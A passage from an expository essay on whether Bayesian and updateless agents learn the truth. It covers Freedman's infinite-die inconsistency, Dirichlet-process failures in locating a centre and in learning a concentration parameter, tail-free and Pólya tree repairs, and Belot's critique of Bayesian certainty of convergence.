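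Suppose a driver gets 1 for driving straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives straight, and −10 for a crash. An updateless agent thinks that nine in ten opponents will predict its policy and choose their best response, and that the tenth never swerves. If its policy is to swerve when it sees that the other driver won't, every opponent drives straight and it always gets −1. If its policy is never to swerve, the nine swerve and the tenth crashes into it, so it averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is better. When two such agents meet, each sees that the other won't swerve, and they crash. An updating agent in either one's place would have swerved and got −1 instead of −10.

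Soto worries that agents may fix policies like this early, while their opinions are still poor, because learning more about an opponent looks disadvantageous. He grants that always updating is also dangerous, since agents that do so may lose most of what they have to bullies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this is not what updatelessness means. In his view, an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant of anything, because it responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted in that branch, which protects it from being harmed by what it learns. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can make its acts depend on evidence whenever that looks best under its prior, but his concern is that the prior also determines which evidence counts. He sees no good rule for choosing that evidence that doesn't itself depend on the agent's beliefs, and agents with different priors will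 choose differently.

A small change to the mugging shows that Yudkowsky's point is stronger than it may look. Suppose the agent has a flat prior over the coin's bias and watches Omega make 100 practice tosses, which all land tails. Omega then makes the toss that counts, and takes the practice tosses into account when it predicts what the agent will do. The two branches that matter both begin with those 100 tails, and under the flat prior the probability that heads comes next is 1/102. That is just below the threshold of 1/101, so the updateless agent refuses to pay. It has learned about the coin as well as any updating agent could. Enough practice tosses would also have corrected a prior that wrongly favoured heads, provided that prior allowed for a bias towards tails.

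The agent cannot use evidence that tells the linked branches apart. In the mugging, this evidence is the result of the toss that counts. In Chicken, it is the sight of an opponent who won't swerve, and on Earth, it is the absence of lizards. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes UDT as an extreme case of a tension between consistency and learning, but how extreme depends on how much is at stake, under the agent's prior, in branches that its observations rule out. If the prior covers a single coin, the stakes are limited to one toss. If the prior is broad enough for the agent to learn about the world from scratch, it may be impossible to keep the stakes small enough for the agent to learn at all, which Demski leaves as an open problem. He sketches some repairs, such as having the agent eventually update on each old fact.

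## Whether a prior that rules nothing out can converge on a falsehood

In a model with finitely many unknowns, an agent that updates on everything it observes will find the truth as long as its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. Freedman showed in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that this condition is too weak when there are infinitely many unknowns. An agent whose prior satisfies it can still become ever more certain of something false, even with unlimited data.

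### A die with infinitely many faces

Freedman's example is an unknown distribution on the positive integers. We can picture it as a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with an unknown probability.

A six-sided die, even a loaded one, has only six probabilities to learn. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) shows that, for a die with any finite number of sides, if a group of agents all give some minimum probability to every reasonable set of hypotheses, their posteriors all concentrate near the observed proportions. This happens for every possible sequence of rolls, without even a null set of exceptions.

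With the infinite die, the agent has only ever seen finitely many faces but has to draw conclusions about all of them. This changes what it means for a hypothesis to be close to the truth. A hypothesis that gets all six probabilities of a six-sided die nearly right predicts the rolls nearly as well as the truth does. But a hypothesis about the infinite die can get the first 25 probabilities nearly right and give face 26 a probability of zero. The first roll of 26 then rules the hypothesis out, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is infinite, however closely it matches the truth elsewhere. A prior can therefore have the truth in its support and still fail the condition in Schwartz's theorem.

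### Freedman's construction

Suppose the true probability of face i is (1/4)(3/4)^(i−1). This is the *geometric distribution* with parameter 1/4, which describes how many times you have to toss a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads to get the first head. The rolls average 4. Under the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, they would average 4/3, and face 1 would come up three quarters of the time instead of one quarter. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first distribution but leads, with probability one, to a posterior concentrated on the second. More generally, if the true die can land on infinitely many faces, then for any false distribution there is a prior that has the truth in its support but leads the agent to that false distribution.

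Call the truth P₀ and the falsehood Q. Kleijn reconstructs the argument in two steps:

1. Freedman chooses distributions Q₁, Q₂, … that approach Q, and gives each some prior probability. He arranges them so that, when the data come from P₀, the posterior odds of each one against the next shrink to zero. The probability in this group keeps moving along the sequence, into smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of Q.
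2. He also chooses distributions P₁, P₂, … that approach P₀, which puts P₀ in the support. The data eventually count against each of these too, so the probability in this group also moves along its sequence. But the prior weights fall so fast along the way that the whole group loses to the first one.

A simplified version shows how the tail of the prior can make the agent converge on a falsehood. The prior puts half its probability on Q itself. P_m is the distribution you get by rolling the true die and rolling again whenever the result is above m. It rules out results above m but keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, so for large m it is close to the truth. For example, P₂₅ differs from the truth by less than 0.001 on any event, because the true die lands above 25 with a probability of only (3/4)^25, or about 0.00075. The prior shares its other half among P₁, P₂, P₃, … in proportion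 to 10^−2, 10^−4, 10^−8 and so on, each the square of the one before.

A roll of i is 3^(i−2) times as probable under P₀ as under Q. Since the rolls average 4, the evidence against Q typically grows by a factor of 9 per roll, reaching about 10^954 after 1,000 rolls. But the highest of those rolls is typically around 26, and a single 26 eliminates every P_m up to P₂₅. The remaining P_m started with a combined probability of about 10^−67,000,000, so a factor of 10^954 makes almost no difference.

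More rolls only make this worse. The evidence against Q, measured in powers of ten, grows in proportion to the number of rolls n. The highest face rolled grows like the logarithm of n, but the exponent in the prior weight doubles with every face, so that exponent grows roughly like n^2.4, faster than the evidence.

Kleijn notes that other weights, which leave more probability in the tail, give a consistent posterior. In this example, halving each weight to get the next, instead of squaring it, is enough. The table gives the posterior odds on the surviving P_m against Q if the rolls average 4.

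| Rolls | Typical highest face | Odds with squared weights | Odds with halved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10^−1,012 | 10^7 |
| 100 | 18 | about 10^−262,000 | 10^90 |
| 1,000 | 26 | about 10^−67,000,000 | 10^947 |

Freedman blames a "serious prejudice about the shape of the tails". The prejudice is harmful here because the prior ties the agent's opinion about face 1 to its opinion about high faces. Every hypothesis that is nearly right about face 1 also gives zero probability to all faces above some number. When a high face comes up, the agent has to reject hypotheses that are nearly right about face 1, and Q remains because it gives every face positive probability.

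The agent will also act on its mistake. After 1,000 rolls, of which about 250 were 1s, it still puts the chance of a 1 at 3/4, so it will buy a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if the next roll is a 1. It loses 25 cents per ticket on average and will keep buying as long as tickets are offered. An updateless agent with the same prior would do the same, since no payoff in one branch depends on what the agent does in another. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because P₀ lies in a set to which the prior assigns probability zero.

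### How many priors fail

Some critics objected that you would have to know the truth to build such a prior, as the P_m show. Freedman answered in 1965 with a theorem about all pairs of a true distribution and a prior, using a topological notion of size.

A set is *nowhere dense* if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set. A set is of the *first category*, or *meagre*, if it is contained in a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. For example, the distributions that give face 26 a probability of zero form a nowhere dense set. Each of them has a distribution close to it that gives face 26 a small positive probability, and all distributions close enough to that one also give face 26 a positive probability. The same is true for every other face, so the distributions that give at least one face a probability of zero form a set of the first category.

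Freedman proved that the pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a set of the first category. For all other pairs, except a further set of the first category, the posterior can concentrate on any nonempty open set of distributions, however far from the truth. At infinitely many sample sizes, the average posterior probability of that set is as close to 1 as you like. The agent keeps becoming nearly certain of different hypotheses, so it never converges, even on a falsehood.

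The proof starts with priors that consider only finitely many distributions. One of these, Q, allows every face, and each of the others forbids at least one. If the true die can land on every face, the forbidden faces all come up eventually, and from then on the agent is certain of Q. There is a prior of this kind arbitrarily close to every other prior. The construction replaces the given prior with a fine finite approximation, removes one very high face from each distribution in it, and adds Q with a tiny weight. At any fixed sample size, all priors close enough to this one also lead to a posterior near Q. Freedman obtains the theorem by repeating the argument for a countable collection of Qs that come close to every distribution. Fabius (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates*, had already extended most of the 1963 results from whole numbers to distributions on the interval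 from 0 to 1.

A set of the first category can have probability one, so the theorem doesn't imply that a Bayesian agent will probably fail. To construct such a set, we can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the first with an open interval of length 0.005, the second with one half as long, and so on, so that the lengths add up to 0.01. Every stretch of the line contains a fraction, so the points left over form a nowhere dense set, yet their total length is at least 0.99. If we repeat this with intervals whose lengths add up to 0.001, then 0.0001, and so on, the points left over in at least one stage form a set of the first category with a total length of 1. An agent with a flat prior on the bent coin's bias is certain that the bias lies in this set.

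A prior can give probability one to the set of truths on which the agent would converge, as Doob's theorem requires, even when that set is of the first category. Freedman's theorem shows that failures to converge don't depend on a rare coincidence between prior and truth. It is harder to say how worried an agent should be, because the theorem doesn't give the probability of encountering a prior and a truth for which the agent fails. Its topology also treats two priors as close when they differ only in their far tails, even though those differences can determine whether the agent learns the truth.

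### "Nobody would ever use a prior like that"

Diaconis and Freedman concede that Freedman built his 1963 priors "with malice aforethought", and they report that Bayesians usually react by saying, "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." In *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a committed Bayesian who trained as a statistician at Stanford recalls largely dismissing such results as "mathematical pathologies".

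The reply has some force against the example with squared weights. It would be strange to think that faces above 10 might be possible but give that possibility less than one chance in 10^1,000 unless Q is true. An agent that really held this opinion would have little reason to object to the result. Diaconis and Freedman themselves say that someone with a sharp prior should use it, and that inconsistency on a set with prior probability zero is then "an irrelevant nuisance".

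Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, defend a more precise version of the reply. They assume that the prior meets Schwartz's condition, so the agent will get the probability of any given interval right but might still get the fine shape of the density wrong. The only example they know of where this happens is Andrew Barron's. The truth is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and half of the prior goes to jagged densities that equal 2 on half of a large number of tiny intervals and 0 on the rest. If a jagged density equals 2 at all n observations, it makes them 2^n times as probable as the truth does. Only about one in 2^n of the most finely divided densities does this, so the two factors roughly cancel and the jagged densities keep a good share of the probability. The smooth densities near the truth have so little prior probability that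 their posterior probability repeatedly falls far below that of the jagged ones.

In Barron's model, the posterior goes wrong only if the truth is exactly uniform. Bariletto and Walker prove that, in a broad class of models, any such failure requires a similar match between the prior and the true distribution, which a statistician could hardly produce without knowing the truth. This is good evidence that agents whose priors meet Schwartz's condition are safe from this failure in practice. The result doesn't cover Freedman's prior, which fails that condition.

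Whether the reply is adequate is still disputed. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, thought that the 1965 theorem still had no adequate answer. The reply is also a claim about what people do, so real cases can refute it. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, reports finding an inconsistent prior with full support while reviewing someone else's work.

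### Priors that always learn

Freedman also gave a constructive answer, which is to choose a prior that is consistent whatever the truth is. The simplest kind uses *stick-breaking*. Think of the total probability of 1 as a stick. Break off a fraction S₁ of it for face 1, then a fraction S₂ of what is left for face 2, and so on:

θ₁ = S₁, θ₂ = S₂(1 − S₁), θ₃ = S₃(1 − S₂)(1 − S₁), …

Here θᵢ is the probability of face i, and the agent treats the fractions as independent, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

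This works because it turns the infinite die into a series of separate coins. Sᵢ is the chance that a roll lands on i, given that it lands on i or higher. Every roll of i or higher is like a toss of a coin with bias Sᵢ, and the agent can update on it by counting, as it did for the bent coin. For our true die, every Sᵢ is 0.25. After 1,000 typical rolls, 250 of them 1s, the agent's estimate of S₁ is 251/1,002, or 0.25. About 75 rolls reach face 10 and 19 of those land on it, so the estimate of S₁₀ is 20/77, or 0.26. Probably no roll has reached face 40, so the estimate of S₄₀ is still the prior mean of 0.5. That is twice the true value, but the error hardly matters because faces that high are so rare. Since the fractions are independent, nothing the agent learns about S₄₀ changes its estimate of S₁.

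*Tail-free* priors generalise this. The agent can hold nearly any opinion about the first N faces, including complicated links between them, and uses independent fractions only for later faces. Diaconis and Freedman give two conditions on these fractions. Each must have a positive chance of falling in any interval between 0 and 1, and their expected values must sum to infinity, which ensures that the whole stick is used.

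Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that mixing a tail-free prior with a lump of probability on a single distribution can make it inconsistent. Even a consistent posterior can give unreliable intervals. The Pitman–Yor process is a relative of stick-breaking in which later fractions tend to be smaller. According to *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021), its posterior is consistent when the truth is discrete, but it can have a bias that shrinks too slowly. In simulations that did not correct for this bias, intervals that should usually have contained the truth could miss it almost every time.

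Tail-free priors give the Bayesian a good practical reply to Freedman's examples. You can take any prior, keep its opinion about the first N faces, and replace the rest with independent fractions. The result is a prior whose posterior always converges on the truth, and by choosing N large enough you can make it as close to your original prior as you like. Diaconis and Freedman point out that people may have fairly clear opinions about some of the faces but are unlikely to be able to quantify an opinion about all of them, so the replacement discards nothing you could have stated.

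### Two priors that nobody could tell apart

However, if a consistent prior lies close to every inconsistent one, the agent's opinions, as far as anyone could elicit them, don't determine whether it will learn.

Alice has the earlier prior, which puts half its probability on Q and the other half on the P_m, with each weight half the one before. Bob has the same weights up to P₁₀₀, but beyond that he gives P_m a weight of 10^−(2^m) and adds the leftover probability to Q. Before any rolls, their probabilities for any event differ by less than 10^−30, so no set of questions or bets could realistically show which of them was which.

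Suppose they now watch rolls of the true die. The chance of rolling above 100 is about 3 in 10 trillion, so for the first few trillion rolls they will probably agree, and both will correctly put the chance of a 1 at about 1/4. Then a roll above 100 comes up. Alice shifts her belief to the P_m not yet ruled out and still says 1/4. Bob becomes almost certain of Q, says 3/4, and never corrects his error. Yet Alice and Bob give positive probability to exactly the same hypotheses, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem each was certain at the start that their forecasts would merge. The true die is one of the cases to which they both gave probability zero.

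Bob's mistake takes trillions of rolls to appear, so it would rarely matter in this case. But the squared weights produced the same mistake within ten rolls, and Diaconis and Freedman expect similar trouble in large finite samples when there are many unknowns. They conclude that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have."

They suggest that an agent could test its prior in advance by making up some data, working out the posterior it would have, and asking whether it would be happy with that opinion. If Bob imagined trillions of rolls, a quarter of them 1s, followed by a single roll above 100, he would find himself predicting a 1 with probability 3/4, and would presumably want to change his prior. But he would have to think of that case first, and nothing in his prior would prompt him to, since he considers the case almost impossible. His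 reason for the change would also come from a view about how he ought to learn from evidence, and his prior doesn't contain that view.

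## Inconsistency under priors that statisticians use

Freedman designed his infinite-die priors to fail. Other priors fail in ordinary problems, such as finding the centre of a set of measurements, even though the statisticians who proposed them expected them to work. Two of the clearest examples involve the *Dirichlet process*, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. Ghosh calls it the most popular prior for an unknown distribution in *Bayesian Density Estimation* (1998).

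To set one up, an agent states a guess G at the distribution and a number α, the *concentration parameter*, which says how many observations the guess is worth. After n observations, its probability that the next one falls in a given interval is

(α × G's probability for the interval + number of observations in the interval) / (α + n)

Suppose G gives negative numbers a probability of 0.5 and α is 10. If 700 of 1,000 observations are negative, the agent puts the chance that the next observation is negative at 705/1,010, or 0.698. This is the same calculation as for a Beta prior on a coin's bias, and the posterior is consistent whatever the true distribution is.

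Under a Dirichlet process prior, though, the agent is certain that the true distribution is discrete, with all its probability on separate points, even if G is a smooth curve. After n observations, it therefore expects the next one to be identical to an earlier one with probability n/(α + n), which is 99 percent in this example. If the true distribution is continuous, no value ever repeats, and the agent would lose every bet on a repeat. Its probabilities for intervals still converge on the truth, so the mistake does little other harm until the agent has something else to learn at the same time.

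### The centre of a symmetric distribution

Suppose each measurement is the sum of an unknown constant θ and a random error, and the agent knows only that the errors are symmetric around zero. Without symmetry, the agent could not use the data to tell a change in θ from a shift in the errors. In 1979, S. R. Dalal proposed a Dirichlet process prior for the error distribution, with each distribution averaged with its mirror image to make it symmetric. Diaconis and Freedman studied this prior with a standard normal prior for θ and a Cauchy distribution as the prior guess for the error distribution. The Cauchy density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), which falls so slowly that very large errors are fairly common.

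For any proposed θ, the agent subtracts θ from each observation and asks how probable the resulting errors are. If the errors are all different, the agent treats each one as a fresh draw from its guess. The likelihood of θ is then the same as if the errors were known to be Cauchy:

L(θ) ∝ the product over all observations of 1/(1 + (Xᵢ − θ)²)

So an agent that meant to keep an open mind about the distribution of the errors estimates θ as if it were sure of that distribution. The only exceptions are values of θ exactly halfway between two observations. The two errors are then mirror images, which count as a repeat, so each midpoint gets positive probability. The Cauchy factors also determine the sizes of these probabilities, which become negligible in the example below.

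Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for large n the sum is close to n times its average. The posterior therefore concentrates where the function

H(θ) = E log[1 + (X − θ)²]

is smallest. Let the true centre be 0, and suppose that half of the observations are very close to a and half are very close to −a. Then

H(θ) = ½ log[(1 + (a − θ)²)(1 + (a + θ)²)] = ½ log[(θ² − (a² − 1))² + 4a²]

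The squared term is the only part that depends on θ. If a is greater than 1, this term is zero at θ = ±√(a² − 1), and H is smallest at these two points. For a = 2, the agent concludes that the centre is near 1.73 or near −1.73.

The agent prefers these values to 0 because a heavy-tailed distribution makes one small error and one large error more probable than two medium ones. Suppose one observation is at 2 and another is at −2. If θ is 0, both errors have size 2, and the likelihood is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. If θ is 1.73, the errors are 0.27 and 3.73, and the likelihood is about 0.93 × 0.067, or 1/16. Each such pair therefore makes the likelihood of the wrong centre 25/16 times larger relative to that of 0, and after 100 observations the ratio is about 5 billion.

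The agent chooses the wrong centre on whichever side happens to have more observations. Each extra observation near 2 multiplies the odds on 1.73 against −1.73 by about 13.9. If 55 of the first 100 observations are near 2, the odds on 1.73 are more than 100 billion to 1. But the lead keeps switching sides, as it does between heads and tails in endless tosses of a fair coin, so the agent repeatedly becomes almost certain of one wrong value and then of the other. In a large sample, its estimate is near each of them with probability about one half.

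Diaconis and Freedman smooth this two-point distribution into a density with three peaks, the tallest at the true centre, but the agent still fails to find that centre. For example, if 5 percent of observations fall in a narrow cluster around 0 and the rest are split between narrow clusters around 2 and −2, the minima of H move only to about ±1.67. The sample mean converges on 0, though, and so does the sample median, because it eventually stays in the middle cluster. A statistician with no prior would therefore find the centre from the same data.

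The failure depends on both the guess and the truth. Diaconis and Freedman report that the estimate is consistent if the true density rises to a single peak and then falls. A normal guess would also have made the estimate consistent, because it replaces the logarithm in H with a squared error, whose average is smallest at the true centre. The same failure occurs with any of the *t-distributions*, which have heavier tails than the normal. An agent might well choose a heavy-tailed guess so that a few wild measurements don't distort its estimate.

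### Was the Dirichlet process a poor choice?

Critics objected that the true density in this example is not in the prior's support, because the Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman reply that the density is in the support, because every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. They add that the Dirichlet process gives probability zero to every particular distribution, and that whichever one causes inconsistency, a critic can afterwards find some feature that distinguishes it from the distributions the prior favours.

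Andrew Barron objected that the Dirichlet process was a poor choice of prior for this problem. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) explain in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* that the prior gave positive probability to distributions that assign nearly the right probabilities to intervals, but none to distributions at a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. A discrete distribution gives probability zero to almost every value that a continuous one produces, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. The prior therefore fails Schwartz's condition, as Freedman's prior for the infinite die did.

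This explains the failure well, but the agent wasn't necessarily careless. The Dirichlet process on its own is consistent for every distribution, including continuous ones, so it was reasonable to expect that adding one unknown number would preserve consistency.

### Learning how much a guess is worth

In the example that Linero encountered while reviewing, an analyst wanted to "express ignorance" about how much weight a guess deserved, and so put a prior on α instead of fixing it. This is natural, because statisticians often estimate many related quantities together, such as the average scores of pupils at different schools, and use the data to determine how far to pull each estimate towards a common value. Learning α would do the same for whole distributions.

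But the data tell the agent about α only through repeats. When the first j observations are all different, the probability that the next one is different too is α/(α + j). The probability that all n are different is therefore

L(α) = α/α × α/(α + 1) × α/(α + 2) × … × α/(α + n − 1)

which increases with α. For ten observations it is about 1 in 3.6 million if α is 1, and 96 percent if α is 1,000. Continuous data never repeat, so every new observation is evidence that α is large, and a large α means that the agent should trust its guess.

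The locations of the observations don't affect what the agent infers about α. Whatever α is, the agent treats distinct observations as fresh draws from G, so G's density at those points multiplies the likelihood of every α equally and cancels. An agent whose guess is badly wrong therefore becomes just as confident in it as one whose guess is nearly right.

Only the prior for α can hold this back, so the outcome depends on the prior's tail. Write α as t × n, which gives the guess a weight of t/(1 + t) in the agent's forecasts. For large n, the logarithm of L(α) is about −n × I(t), where

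I(t) = (1 + t) log(1 + 1/t) − 1

An exponential prior with rate c has a density proportional to e^(−cα), which subtracts c × t × n from the logarithm. Both terms grow in proportion to n, so neither overwhelms the other. The posterior settles at the t that makes I(t) + ct smallest, which is the solution of

1/t − log(1 + 1/t) = c

For c = 1, t is about 0.466. The agent's opinion converges on a mixture that gives 68 percent of the weight to the truth and 32 percent to the guess, and further data do not change these weights.

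A half-normal prior, the positive half of a normal curve centred at zero, penalises large α in proportion to α². That penalty grows faster than n, so t shrinks to zero and the posterior is consistent. A half-Cauchy prior penalises large α only in proportion to log α. The evidence from the lack of repeats then overwhelms this penalty, so t grows without limit and the agent ends up believing its original guess.

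| Prior for α | Truth's share in the limit | Guess's share in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 100% | 0% |
| Exponential, mean 0.1 | 93% | 7% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 68% | 32% |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 34% | 66% |
| Half-Cauchy | 0% | 100% |

These priors can appear to give an agent's guess very little weight at first. An agent with the exponential prior of mean 1 expects its guess to be worth about one observation, and assigns a probability of about 10^−202 to its being worth more than 466. After 1,000 observations with different values, it concludes that the guess is worth about 466, because with α = 1 the probability of 1,000 different values is even smaller, about 10^−2,568.

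With a half-Cauchy prior of scale 1, the agent gives the data less weight as it collects more of them. The data have about a fifth of the weight in its forecasts after ten observations, but only about 0.2 percent after 1,000.

These errors affect what the agent does. Suppose 90 percent of observations are negative, and the agent's guess was 50 percent. With the exponential prior of mean 1, it will settle on 77 percent and keep refusing to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next observation is negative. It could see from its records that such tickets are worth 90 cents, but it reached 77 percent by conditioning on those same records.

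Earlier examples had hinted at the problem. In 1992, Ferguson and two colleagues considered a prior that gives half its probability to a Dirichlet process and half to G itself. G is equivalent to a Dirichlet process with infinite α, so it makes repeats impossible, and the agent becomes certain of G. Freedman and Diaconis had shown in 1983 that the problem disappears if the prior sets an upper limit on α. Linero thinks it is reasonable to learn α from data, but that Bayesian updating is the wrong way to do it with this model. He suggests choosing the α that best predicts held-out observations, which would use the data without conditioning on them.

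### A fair coin among complicated theories

The third example, from Diaconis and Freedman's *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, does not involve the Dirichlet process. An agent wants to know how the chance of a yes-or-no response depends on a person's traits. Each person has an infinite list of traits, each present or absent. Under theory 0, the traits don't matter, so everyone has the same unknown chance of a yes. Under theory k, only the first k traits matter, and each of their 2^k combinations has its own unknown chance. The agent gives theory k a prior weight of 1/(k + 1)² and treats every unknown chance as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

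Suppose that everyone's chance is one half, so theory 0 is true. The agent studies 2^n people, one for each combination of the first n traits. Under theory n or any more complicated theory, each person has a separate chance that could be anything from 0 to 1, so each person's single response has a probability of one half. Theory 0 spreads its probability over all the chances that everyone might share, most of which fit the data badly. The complicated theories therefore give the data about 0.8 × 2^(n/2) times the probability that theory 0 does.

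This advantage grows faster than the prior weights fall. The odds on theories n and above against theory 0 are about 2.4 to 1 with 1,024 people, 40 to 1 with a million and 860 to 1 with a billion. The agent becomes convinced that people differ greatly in their chances of responding, and might spend money finding out which traits are responsible. If each theory had half the weight of the one before, the weights would fall fast enough for the agent to converge on the truth.

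The prior with weights of 1/(k + 1)² is consistent for every truth except the one in which everyone's chance of a yes is one half. A researcher could easily meet this exception, for example when the traits being studied have no effect and yes and no are equally likely. If the responses are measurements with normal errors rather than yes-or-no answers, and the unknown averages have standard normal priors, the posterior is always consistent.

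### Conditions that guarantee convergence

The best-known repair is to use a prior that meets Schwartz's condition. Ghosh describes how this helps with finding the centre. The Dirichlet process is consistent because it is tail-free, and making the distribution symmetric around an unknown centre destroys that property. Schwartz's condition still holds after the agent adds a finite number of unknowns such as θ. Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi (1999), in *Consistent semiparametric Bayesian inference about a location parameter*, used this condition to find priors that do locate the centre.

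Schwartz's condition doesn't ensure that the agent gets the fine shape of a density right, so Barron and colleagues add a second condition, which limits how much prior probability goes to very jagged densities. For each sample size n, all but an exponentially small part of the prior must go to densities that each lie under one of at most e^(cn) curves, where c is a small constant. The probability that any one badly wrong curve fits the data by luck also falls exponentially as n grows. If it falls faster than the number of curves grows, no badly wrong curve is likely to fit once there is enough data.

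A *Pólya tree* prior can meet both conditions. It cuts the range of the data in half, divides the probability between the halves by a random fraction, and keeps repeating this within each half. In the version that Barron and colleagues work out, the fractions at the k-th cut have a Beta(8^k, 8^k) distribution, so they are very likely to be close to one half when k is large. At the fifth cut, the agent's opinion about how each sixteenth of the range divides is worth 65,536 observations in that sixteenth, or about a million in all. The posterior is consistent because the agent starts with a strong opinion that the density is smooth at fine scales. If that opinion is wrong, the agent will need a great deal of data to correct it.

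A more popular fix smooths the Dirichlet process by replacing each of its points with a small normal curve. The result, a *Dirichlet process mixture*, is a proper density, so the absence of repeats no longer counts as evidence for a large α. Ghosh reports that the posterior is consistent for many smooth densities, although the tails of the guess must suit those of the truth if the data have no upper or lower limit. Linero confirms that an agent using such a mixture can safely give α its own prior, but adds that these models have more settings to choose and are harder to fit.

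An agent that learns the density this way may still get other questions wrong, such as how many groups the data come from. Suppose the data are measurements of three species of flower. According to *Inconsistency of Pitman–Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), the posterior for the number of groups does not concentrate on the true number. The result covers Dirichlet process mixtures and nearly all the usual choices of curve, including normal ones. The agent could forecast the next measurement well with this prior, but could not rely on it to decide how many greenhouses to set aside if each species needs its own.

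In the fair coin example, the prior meets Schwartz's condition, since theory 0 has positive probability and allows chances arbitrarily close to one half. The agent gets the average response of any large group right, but it is still wrong about how much individuals differ. As in the density problems that Bariletto and Walker studied, the failure depends on a match between prior and truth, because a uniform prior makes each response exactly as unpredictable as a fair coin does. But nobody had to arrange this match, since uniform priors are a common default and chances of one half are common in the world. This weakens the general claim that inconsistency is only a concern for artificial priors, though it doesn't affect Bariletto and Walker's theorem.

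### Checking a prior on imaginary data

An agent can also test its prior on made-up data, as Bob might have done with the infinite die. Diaconis and Freedman call this the "what if" method and trace it to I. J. Good's "device of imaginary results" from 1950. For the prior with the Cauchy guess, they recommend generating data from the density with three peaks. The posterior would swing between two wrong values, which is a strong reason to change the prior.

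They also work out which imaginary data are most useful by calculating how much a small change in the prior can change the posterior. In most standard problems, the maximum factor is the highest probability that any hypothesis gives to the data, divided by the probability that the agent's prior gave to them. Suppose an agent measures an unknown quantity once, and both the agent's prior and the measurement error are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the measurement equals the prior mean, the posterior can change by up to 1.4 times as much as the prior. If it is six units away, the factor is about 11,000. The agent should therefore concentrate on imaginary data that it considers very unlikely.

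The method works well on Linero's example, since any thousand different numbers that don't follow the guess will expose the fault. The problem with the centre is harder, because the agent has to think of data with several separate clusters. The fair coin is harder still, because an agent that simulated 1,024 people would find odds of only 2.4 to 1 against the true theory, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. It would have to simulate larger samples to discover that the odds get worse.

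## Whether a Bayesian's own certainty of convergence is a reason to expect it

Doob's theorem applied to Bob as much as to Alice, so before the first roll of the infinite die Bob was certain that his opinion would converge on the truth, but it didn't. The theorem gives failure a probability of zero only according to the agent's own prior. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* quotes Clark Glymour's 1980 remark that the theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it. Philosophers disagree about whether this certainty is reassuring, worthless or a defect.

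### Is the number rational?

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that a Bayesian's certainty of convergence is a defect ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In one of his examples, an agent sees the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, one at a time, and has to judge whether the number is rational. A number is rational exactly when its digits eventually repeat, as in 0.010101…, which is 1/3 in binary. No finite run of digits settles the question, because any run can be the start of a rational or an irrational number. Belot asks only that the agent's probability for "rational" eventually stay at one half or above if the number is rational, and below one half if it isn't.

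Suppose the agent gives probability one half to the digits coming from a fair coin, which would almost certainly produce an irrational number. It lists the rational numbers and divides the other half among them, giving each a tenth of the weight of the one before. Zero comes first, with a weight of 0.45. A fair coin has a 1/1,024 chance of producing ten zeros in a row, so if the first ten digits are zeros, the agent favours "rational" by more than 900 to 1.

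Someone who chooses the digits can reverse this opinion by repeatedly showing the digit that rules out the heaviest remaining rational number. Each digit cuts the total weight of the rational numbers to at most a tenth and halves the weight of the coin hypothesis, so the odds on "rational" fall by a factor of at least five. Five digits are enough to make the agent favour "irrational". To reverse its opinion again, they can pick any remaining rational number and show its digits. That number's weight stays the same while the coin's halves with each digit, so the agent eventually favours "rational" again. If they keep alternating, the agent never stops changing its mind.

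Belot proves that sequences like this are topologically typical whenever, as with this prior, finite data can always push the agent either way. The sequences on which such an agent changes its mind only finitely many times form a set of the first category, in a topology where two sequences are close if they agree on a long initial run. The proof relies on the fact that any finite run can be extended to force as many further changes of mind as you like. Agents with other priors also fail on infinitely many sequences, and for any finite run of digits, some of those sequences begin with it. Yet every agent assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails.

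Belot objects that a Bayesian agent is not allowed to think it might fail on this problem, even when it knows that Bayesians can fail on it. He doesn't blame Bayesians for failing, since other methods fail too.

Belot has another example, about ordinary forecasts, that answers the objection that the question of whether the number is rational is too strange to matter. The objection is that the agent learns every digit, so it gets the answer to any question that finitely many digits settle, and no bet on whether the number is rational would ever pay out. In Belot's other example, a forecaster states each day the probability of snow for the next day. In 1982 Philip Dawid showed that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, which means that the average forecast comes to match the share of snowy days, both for days with forecasts of at least one half and for the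 other days. Belot shows that every such forecaster fails to be calibrated on typical weather sequences. For example, if it snows exactly when the forecast is below one half, the forecaster loses every even-money bet on the outcome it thinks more likely.

### What "typical" measures here

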